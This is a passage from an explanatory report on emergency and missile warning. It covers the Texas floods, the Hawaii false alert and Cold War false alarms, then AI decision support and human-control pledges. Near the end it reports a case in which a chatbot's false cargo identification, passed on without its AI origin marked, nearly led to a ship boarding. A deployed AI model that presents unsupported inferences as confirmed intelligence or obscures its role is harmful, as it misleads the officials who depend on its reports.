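Kerrville, downstream, did much worse, getting its first phone alert at 5:34 a.m., an estimated 26 minutes before the flood. Forecasters had predicted moderate flooding there in the 3:33 river flood warning, but the Weather Service does not send that type of warning to phones. If it did, Kerrville would have had nearly two and a half hours of notice.

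The Weather Service aims to give 65 minutes' notice of flash floods. NOAA, its parent agency, objected that this goal applies to the average of many warnings, and said the office had averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods over several days. The inspector general replied that an average hides differences between communities. Hunt and Kerrville together average 66 minutes, which meets the goal even though Kerrville got less than half the intended notice.

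The third link failed most seriously. When the flood began, Kerr County's sheriff and its emergency management coordinator were asleep and its top executive was out of town, according to AP's *Kerr County's top leaders were asleep, out of town* (2025). Someone had to activate the county's own alert system, CodeRED, by hand. In NewsNation's *Replace the people that failed us*, a former county official said there was "no automation at all". KSAT's *Kerr County leaders not ready to answer questions on delayed CodeRED Alert* (2025) reports that the alert went out more than an hour after a first responder asked for it.

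The Weather Service also had weak points in its contact with local officials. The post of warning coordination meteorologist, who maintains that contact, was vacant, and some Kerr County officials had no account on the service's chat system. The staff said the vacancy did not affect their response.

The text on people's phones may not have helped either. The 1:14 message told people not to travel unless they were fleeing an area subject to flooding or under an evacuation order, so someone woken in a riverside cabin had to work out that the exception applied to them. The full 4:03 warning told people to seek higher ground, but the short versions sent to phones at 4:03 and 5:34 did not.

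Twenty-five campers, two counsellors and the co-executive director, Dick Eastland, died at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp near Hunt. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that, under the camp's written emergency plan, campers were to stay in their cabins during a flood and wait for instructions, and that the camp did not allow phones in the cabins. The warning could therefore reach the children only through senior staff. If anyone had set a flood level for abandoning the cabins, only Eastland would have known it. At about 1:45 a.m., he woke his son to help secure boats, but they saw no threat to the cabins. He did not begin an evacuation, by vehicle, until shortly after 3:00. The committees concluded that until then everyone could have walked the short distance to safer ground.

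Severe floods returned to the area in July 2026, after Texas approved $50 million for warning systems, river monitoring and other disaster infrastructure. Inside Climate News' *Another Round of Floods Devastates Texas Hill Country* (2026) reports that the Weather Service briefed local officials before the storms and that some rain gauges sent automatic notices to residents. At least two people died, and crews rescued more than 500. Officials credited the improvements, which may well have saved lives. But the rain fell over several days instead of a few hours, and residents remembered the previous year, so the lower death toll does not show how much the new equipment contributed.

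### The Hawaii missile alert

A person who must approve an alert can also cause a false alarm. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile, although no sensor had detected one. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications.

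The night supervisor decided to run an unannounced missile drill during the 8:00 a.m. shift change, when responding would be difficult. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the departing officers, so was not in place to supervise. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the words "this is not a drill", which did not belong in the drill script.

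One officer later reported hearing only the second phrase. At the alert terminal, the officer chose the live missile alert from a drop-down menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" It used the same prompt for tests and did not show the selected message again. The officer clicked yes, and the alert went out at 8:07 without requiring anyone else's approval.

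The officer refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, so Wiley could not say whether the officer believed there was an attack or chose the live message by accident. A clearer menu can prevent an accidental live alert, but it will not stop an officer who believes the attack is real. Checking with the other officers in the room would probably have helped, because they had heard the word "exercise" and knew it was a drill. So would a call back to Pacific Command, which knew there was no missile.

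About two minutes after the alert, at 8:09, the agency's director had told the governor that it was false. The agency cancelled further transmission at 8:12, but the alert stayed on phones that had already received it, and residents received no notice that they were safe. The agency first publicly denied the threat on social media at 8:20. The governor did not repeat the denial until 8:24, because he did not know his Twitter password. Staff met at 8:27 to discuss sending a correction through the alert system, then telephoned the federal agency that runs it. After 45 seconds, everyone on the call agreed on the type of message. An official began writing it at 8:31, and it went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so many residents probably waited past the expected time of impact without an official correction on their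 phones.

### Releasing and cancelling alerts

Hawaii's agency responded by requiring two qualified officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. A second person is most useful if they check the original source, or at least form their own view before hearing their colleague's, because approval based only on trust in the first officer adds no independent check.

Requiring two people to approve an alert also makes a real warning more likely to fail. If each official is unreachable 5 per cent of the time, a rule that needs one named official fails 5 per cent of the time, and a rule that needs two named officials fails almost 10 per cent of the time. If any two of three officials may approve the alert, the failure rate is only about 0.7 per cent. These calculations assume that absences are unrelated, but in Kerr County three leaders were unavailable on the same holiday night. An agency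 can avoid much of this risk by keeping two authorised people on shift, though a rural county may not be able to afford that. A county could instead let one person release a flood alert if nobody else answers within a few minutes, since an unnecessary flood alert does less harm than an unnecessary missile alert.

Test and live alerts need separate screens. Wiley found that agencies commonly put live alerts behind a different login or in a separate program, and that other software uses colours or watermarks to distinguish the two. In Hawaii, both used the same screen and login. A separate screen does not help if the test message looks real, as in the American missile-warning exercise of 1979. The FCC therefore recommended that Hawaii's missile tests leave out the phrase "This is not a drill", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

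A correction should go to the same phones as the alert and be written in advance. In 2018, staff at Hawaii's agency did not meet to discuss a correction until 20 minutes after the alert, and later took about 14 minutes to write and issue it. The agency has since prepared a correction message, but someone must still decide when to cancel an alert. Cancelling a true alert by mistake may be worse than never sending it, because people will leave shelter believing they are safe. The person cancelling therefore needs positive evidence that there is no threat, such as Pacific Command's confirmation or a sea gauge that shows no destructive wave, and not just a lack of further alarms.

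Organisations can also decide in advance how they will respond to each alert. ShakeAlert has to work this way, but people who receive slower warnings can do the same. A riverside camp, for example, could have everyone walk uphill whenever a flash flood warning covers its location. On most of those nights, the river would not reach the cabins, and the children would lose some sleep unnecessarily. At Camp Mystic, everyone would have gone uphill soon after 1:14 a.m. under such a rule, if someone awake had received the warning.

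## Missile-attack warning and its false alarms

A missile warning can leave even less time than a flash flood warning, and nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. The United States therefore put several stages of human checking between its sensors and its president. False and ambiguous alarms tested those stages repeatedly in 1979 and 1980, and officials recorded what happened in unusual detail.

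### From a heat signal to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the warning procedure. Infrared satellites would give the first sign of an attack by detecting heat from rocket motors, which the system compared with heat from earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars would then look for the missiles. Pave Paws radars on the US coasts should find a submarine-launched missile within minutes. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain, should find a land-based missile several minutes later. According to Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and submarine-launched missiles ten minutes or less.

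Four command posts assessed the data. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The other two were the Pentagon's, one in the building itself and an alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four posts, but the other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. SAC could therefore check NORAD's account of a submarine attack against the data it received directly, but it relied on NORAD for the BMEWS radars' findings.

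NORAD had to judge whether the data meant that North America was under attack, and it reported this judgement separately from its confidence that the warning system was working properly. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts discussed them in up to three kinds of conference, each with more senior members than the last. The table gives Hart and Goldwater's count of these conferences from January 1979 to June 1980.

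| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | To decide whether the data showed a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | To assess the threat and start protecting US forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | To deal with a threat that had persisted | 0 |

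Routine conferences dealt with harmless events that the sensors had detected, or with sensor changes that might produce odd readings. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so other heat sources often triggered them.

Press accounts, including Phillips's, give 148 conferences about possible threats and five threat assessment conferences. The fifth is for the alarm of 6 June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, also includes that alarm. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day as the alarm, records that officers dealt with it without a threat assessment conference, which supports the senators' count of four.

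Duty officers held an average of nearly seven routine conferences a day and discussed a possible attack about twice a week. This gave them far more practice than an operator who sees one false alarm every two years, but none of it involved a real attack.

Two of the four threat assessments began with sensor readings that NORAD could not immediately explain. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at 4 a.m. Odom (1979) writes in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that NORAD kept repeating "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The rules called for another conference, to include Brzezinski and the defence secretary,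 but the Pentagon's duty officer decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Hart and Goldwater attribute this alarm to a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object seem a less likely cause, and that the software should have been able to recognise one.

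On 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then the US Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post had begun to taxi.

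### Test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from a test scenario and ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, described the response to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*.

NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began to alert the other command posts and verify the data. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the sensors' own data did not match NORAD's display, and NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, although both were working normally.

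The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm, according to Brown. The Air Force Historical Foundation says eight minutes passed before NORAD gave its assessment that no attack was under way. The times may differ because Brown was timing the conference's conclusion rather than NORAD's formal assessment.

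Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts disagree about what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Phillips reports that the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missile silos were alerted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that bomber crews went to their planes, and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Part of the disagreement could be because telling crews to get ready may not have counted as raising the official alert level, but Brown's account is hard to reconcile with the report about the bomber crews.

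The best-known story about that day is also uncertain. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account and dates it to 9 November. But Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and the hour and rising count fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well, since it began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour.

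Nobody established exactly how the test data reached the live screens. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive, the source was software for testing NORAD's computers. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both (Hartinger, 1980).

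Brown told Carter that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that the system treated test data as real twice more in March 1980. On 5 March, a computer at a new Pave Paws radar treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position because of a mistaken instruction from the United States. In both cases staff quickly recognised the error and no forces moved. On 6 March, it helped that everyone involved had known about the test for three days and was connected by telephone.

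NORAD later built a separate $16 million test centre so that engineers could develop and test software away from the live system.

### A failed chip

The alarms of May and June 1980 came from a fault in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. NORAD constantly checked that the lines were working by sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When a 46-cent chip failed, the equipment began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

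On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began an investigation. The fault recurred on 3 June and lasted much longer. The timings below come from Hart and Goldwater's account and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter.

| Time after first alarm | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles. The number soon rose to 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. |
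| Less than 2 minutes | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 6 minutes | After clearing for a time, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS. |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and its duty officer called a missile display conference. The screen then showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. |
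| Before 32 minutes | The duty officer called a threat assessment conference. NORAD confirmed that there was no attack, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ended. |
| 33 minutes | SAC ended its alert. |

Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence expected in an attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. NORAD's own screen never showed the false data, because its information came by another route.

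The officers' caution still caused forces to move. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also led the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft left after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the error, and the error recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and bomber crews again started their engines. A software check that engineers had added after the previous alarm did not immediately catch the error. The command posts held a missile display conference two minutes after the false data appeared, and NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the displays. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

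Investigators identified the chip as the cause, though the National Security Archive reports that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. The design of the messages had made the fault much more serious, because line checks resembled attack warnings and a single error could turn a check into a warning. NORAD's staff also had no display of the messages they were sending.

### New rules for moving forces

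Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert bomber and tanker crews after any indication of an attack. This protected the aircraft, which would have only minutes to escape, but it also meant that a fault in one communications channel could alert the crews.

The talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* says that, under the new rules, SAC would not prepare its forces until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning or SAC received data directly from the satellites or Pave Paws. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also ordered commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless a sensor directly confirmed them. In effect, the command posts required stronger evidence to act on an alarm than to investigate it.

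NORAD changed the line checks so that they no longer resembled attack warnings. It also added software to check outgoing messages, an alarm that sounded when a real warning message went out, and a display of what the other command posts were receiving.

*Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article by an Air Force officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that no significant action normally occurred until a second source verified the satellites' report, but that early and substantial evidence from a single source could be an exception. Waiting for radar confirmation is safer if the alarm is false, but in a real attack it uses up time that bomber crews may need to escape, particularly from submarine-launched missiles.

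### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 25 to 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite-warning centre near Moscow. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. The alarm came less than a month after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and while the KGB was running RYAN, a programme to look for signs of a Western nuclear attack.

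In interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

Accounts differ on how much each reason influenced Petrov. In some, the lack of radar confirmation helped him decide. In others, he reported a false alarm before the lack of radar detections confirmed it. The second version is plausible because ground radars could not have detected the missiles until well into their flight. Petrov also described a gut feeling and said he had thought the chances that the alarm was real were about even.

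Accounts also differ on how close the alarm came to causing a war. Petrov, often described as the man who saved the world, had no authority to launch missiles. Russia's mission to the United Nations later said that a launch decision would have required confirmation from several systems. Even so, if he had reported the alarm as a real attack, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether it was real, and a trained officer's assessment would have supported the computer's warning.

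Stanislav Petrov judged the 1983 alarm false mainly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. This reason was a useful check because it came from his understanding of nuclear strategy rather than from a sensor, so a satellite fault could not affect it. It could also have been wrong, since an attacker might have begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders or command posts.

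On 25 January 1995, a weather rocket launched off the coast of Norway looked on Russian radar like the start of an American nuclear attack, according to the Arms Control Association. President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system in response. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The radars had correctly detected a large rocket, so a more accurate sensor would not necessarily have prevented the alarm.

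### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

Brown told Carter that the response to the November 1979 alarm was reassuring because the system had corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that the "total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people had recognised the computers' mistakes. They denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war.

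Considerable evidence supports this view. In November and June, officers compared the false displays with data directly from sensors. In October, they noticed that a second radar had detected nothing. None of these alarms led to a missile attack conference, and many further steps separated an alert from a launch. The people who made the judgements were also following procedures.

But four threat assessments are too few for their outcomes alone to establish much. Evidence about how officers reached their conclusions is more informative.

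Some features of the alarms also made them easier to reject. The chip sent random-looking numbers that differed between command posts. A fault that sent the same believable attack to every screen would have been much more dangerous. The test data of November 1979 looked realistic, but officers rejected them because the sensors were working and showed no attack. The decision would have been harder if a satellite had been out of service.

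Timing also helped. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that a false alarm could have had worse results if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such a coincidence was possible, since the Soviet training launch of 14 March came only eight days after test data had last appeared as real and less than three months before the chip failed. In a crisis, each side might also move its forces and test its equipment more often, which would make a false alarm more likely to coincide with real activity.

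One side's response to a false alarm could create a real signal for the other. After the November alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman (1979), a senior adviser at the State Department, took it more seriously and asked whether Americans would not worry if a Soviet false alarm had sent a dozen planes into the air. He also wrote that false alerts were not rare and that "complacency" about them disturbed him.

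In 1980, journalists asked a US defence official whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning system and respond to it, starting a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, the official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The American procedures checked whether an attack on the United States was real, but did much less to check how American precautions would look in Moscow.

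Officers had recognised erroneous data in June, but some confusion followed while they looked for the source. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first. Brown similarly wanted to prevent repeated false alarms from causing people to ignore a real one. A record of rejecting false alarms cannot show whether officers would recognise and deal with a real attack that followed them.

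The safeguards therefore deserve much of the credit, but circumstances also helped. Independent sensor data exposed the errors, and officers had little reason to believe a surprise attack was under way when conditions were calm. The official reports are less convincing when they use this success as evidence of how the system would perform in a crisis.

### Where AI stands in missile warning

AI could be used in missile warning to distinguish rocket heat from sunlight, combine reports from different sensors, estimate where a missile will land, or advise commanders on what the evidence means. These uses carry different risks, and governments publish little about which ones they have adopted.

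The best-documented American example is Northrop Grumman's machine-learning software for the infrared satellites, described earlier. The company's claims are evidence that it developed the software and planned to deliver it, but not of how duty crews use it or how well it works in service. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help with nuclear decision-making but should never make the decisions. He was describing a policy and a direction of development rather than a particular warning system.

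Public evidence about China mainly concerns plans and interest. The Jamestown Foundation study discussed earlier describes this interest but does not show that Chinese warning centres already use AI to merge sensor data or recognise false alarms.

Evidence about Russia is even weaker. Writers often mention Perimeter, a Soviet system that could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with leaders. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in an underground bunker would still have had to launch the command rockets that transmitted the orders. Perimeter shows that Soviet planners were willing to automate much of a retaliatory strike, but not that Russia uses machine learning to detect an incoming attack.

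Claims that any of the three countries has handed its nuclear warning or launch decisions to AI are therefore speculation. But because of secrecy, a lack of public evidence cannot rule out more limited uses.

#### What AI might improve

The main argument for AI is that it could recognise harmless sensor readings faster and more accurately. Earlier alarms suggest where this would and would not help.

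| Alarm | Source of the problem | Would better classification have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar track, possibly from a falling rocket body | Possibly |
| 9 November 1979 | Realistic test data on a live display | Probably not, without a record of where the data came from |
| 14 March 1980 | Real missiles with an uncertain destination | Possibly, if it narrowed the landing area sooner |
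| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A fault after the data had been analysed | No, but a simple check on outgoing messages could have |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight that resembled rocket heat | Probably, if the software had learned from similar cases |
| 25 January 1995 | A real rocket with a peaceful purpose | Only if the software also had Norway's notice |

AI might have helped with several of these alarms, but simpler measures, such as NORAD's separate test centre and new message format, would have prevented some of the most serious ones.

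Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If a submarine-launched missile takes ten minutes to arrive and the warning staff need six to assess it, the president has four minutes left. If software cuts the assessment to three minutes, the president has seven. A government could benefit by using the extra minutes to look for more evidence. But if it used them to prepare a faster launch, leaders might have no more time to reflect than before.

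Some of the time spent assessing an alarm is valuable because it allows independent evidence to arrive. During the earlier alarms, officers telephoned other command posts and waited to see whether radars would confirm the satellites' reports. Software can speed up calculations, but it cannot make a missile appear above a radar's horizon any sooner, so skipping the wait would mean giving up the radar evidence.

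#### What AI might make worse

Combining sensor data in one AI system could remove the disagreements that exposed earlier errors. In June 1980, SAC's officers knew something was wrong partly because their screen differed from NORAD's. Keeping a direct feed from each sensor would reduce this danger if officers had time to check it.

A program trained without data from a real attack may still report high confidence in an unfamiliar case. The new rules of 1980 show how such confidence might affect forces. They allowed SAC to prepare its aircraft after NORAD reported medium or high confidence, even if SAC had no direct sensor data. If software produced that rating under a similar rule today, a person would still give the order, but the software would largely determine whether the conditions for it had been met. An officer who had watched the software correctly reject thousands of false tracks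 might be reluctant to overrule it.

AI could still be a useful extra check if it worked from separate data and could only prompt people to look again. The case for it is much weaker if it replaces an existing check or controls the only summary that senior officers see. The past false alarms support using better software to sort sensor readings, but they give little support for letting one program determine how much confidence everyone should have in the result.

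### What pledges of human control cover

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had publicly agreed on this, but the statement was not a treaty and provided no way to check what either side was doing.

The statement also covered only a narrow part of the process, the decision to launch. Suppose software detects an apparent attack, combines the sensor data and reports high confidence, and a president then has six minutes to decide whether to launch. This arrangement fits the statement because a human controls the decision, even though the president may have no practical way to question the warning. A government could even replace an officer in Petrov's position with software and still comply, as long as a person later decided whether to launch.

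Some other commitments are broader. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear use. This pledge covers at least part of the warning process, as does the similarly worded American framework of 2024, but neither specifies what the human must do.

Russia has joined neither the Biden-Xi statement nor the pledge by the three Western powers. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution covered more of the system than the launch decision, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states and cannot determine how a country designs its warning displays, whether it keeps separate sensor feeds, or how much time its officers have to challenge a computer.

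A pledge about missile-attack warning could require a person to examine evidence from at least two independent sources before reporting high confidence in a warning, and allow that person to report doubt without a superior's approval. Other governments would have difficulty verifying such a pledge, because a country that revealed exactly how it checks warnings might show an enemy how to deceive its system.

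## Software that interprets evidence and proposes action

In 1995 Russian radars correctly detected a rocket off Norway, but people misjudged what it meant. After a system detects something, somebody still has to interpret it and propose a response. Software can help with both. A decision-support system organises evidence or proposes options for the person making the decision, and a language model can explain a set of reports and recommend a response in the same answer.

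Errors of interpretation are harder to measure than errors of detection. Engineers can test a radar on rockets whose launch times they know, but they have far fewer known cases for testing whether software correctly identifies a government's preparations for war.

### RYAN and the search for signs

RYAN, the Soviet intelligence programme running when Petrov's alarm sounded, was an attempt to infer an enemy's intentions from small signs. The KGB began it in 1981 because its leaders feared that the United States might be preparing a surprise nuclear attack. An attack would need preparations, so Moscow gave KGB officers abroad a list of indicators to watch, including lights on late in government offices, blood drives and the movements of senior officials.

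Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that officers who did not believe an attack was coming still reported things that matched the list, because Moscow had asked for them. He said these reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

This can happen even if nobody lies. Suppose officers watch 50 independent indicators, and each looks unusual in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. They will find at least one unusual sign in 92 per cent of those weeks, and two or three in an average week. Now suppose that each indicator would look unusual 20 per cent of the time before a real attack, or four times as often. Officers asked for signs of an attack might report three unusual indicators and leave out the 47 that looked normal. An analyst in Moscow who saw only those three might multiply the odds of an attack by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If the analyst also counted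 the other 47, the odds would fall to about a fiftieth of their original level.

The KGB also used a computer model, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a 1990 review of the war scare, declassified in 2015. The model weighed military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet power as a share of American power. The KGB assumed that the United States would be more tempted to strike as that share fell. The score could therefore indicate growing danger because the Soviet economy was doing badly, even if the United States had not prepared an attack.

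In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces took unusual precautions. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The board thought the fear was genuine and criticised American analysts for doubting it. Analysts on both sides fitted evidence about the other's behaviour to what they already believed.

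### The report about a Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) report that a false identification nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. That spring, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The story relies on unnamed sources, and the US government has not confirmed it.

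In CNN's account, as retold by Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the error.

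According to Hindustan Times, four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. A boarding could have led to a serious confrontation with China, but nobody can know whether fighting would have followed.

CNN could not determine what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that CNN did not say where the ship was going. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that the account also does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how officials found the mistake. A defence official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy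 Almost Started War With China* declined to discuss specific intelligence reports, but said the department was committed to rigorously verifying intelligence.

#### How the finding lost its origins

If CNN's account is right, the claim about the cargo lost part of its provenance (the record of where it came from) at each step. The last column of the table is partly inference because the report is unpublished.

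| Step | What it added | What later readers probably could not see |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst receives intelligence about the manifest | A description of the listed cargo | How reliable the description was |
| The chatbot combines it with other sources | An identification of the cargo | Which parts came from the manifest, which from intercepts, and which from the chatbot's own inference |
| AI turns the finding into a report | Standard headings and wording | That the central claim began as a chatbot's answer |
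| The analyst circulates the report | The standing of official intelligence | Whether anyone else had checked the identification |
| Commanders prepare the boarding | Orders, aircraft and armed personnel | How little evidence all this activity rested on |

Officials seem to have learned about AI's role only when they examined the report closely, which suggests that the report did not make it obvious. Readers use the standard format as a clue to reliability because it normally indicates that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. Software can now produce that format even when no one has weighed them.

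The mixture of sources could also have misled a careful reader, because a finding based on both open sources and intercepts sounds as if two independent sources confirmed it. If the intercepts showed only that the ship existed and where it was sailing, the identification of the cargo came from the chatbot alone, and rewriting it in better prose added no evidence.

Cargoes of nuclear-weapons parts are so rare that even an accurate chatbot could flag mostly harmless shipments, unless the analyst already had other reasons to suspect a ship. Chatbots also normally answer in sentences, without a measured hit rate or false-alarm rate, so a reader cannot calculate how likely an answer is to be right.

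#### Whose error it was

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that long before AI, careless officers failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI also increases the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it.

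Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who apparently had the intelligence about the manifest and could have compared it with the chatbot's answer. It fits the officers who received the report less well, because they could hardly give a machine's output too much weight if they didn't know it came from a machine. Telling them to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had indicated where AI was used.

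The closer human review did stop the operation, but aircraft were reportedly already in the air. An earlier check could have taken much less effort, since someone could have compared the identification with the original manifest intelligence before the report went out. One of CNN's sources said this was not the only false report of its kind. If so, the ship incident may be known mainly because someone caught the mistake, and false reports that led to less dramatic decisions might never come to light.

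### The school at Minab

A fast process that uses AI can go wrong even when the AI invents nothing. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

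The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website, but American targeting data still listed the building as part of the base.

An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

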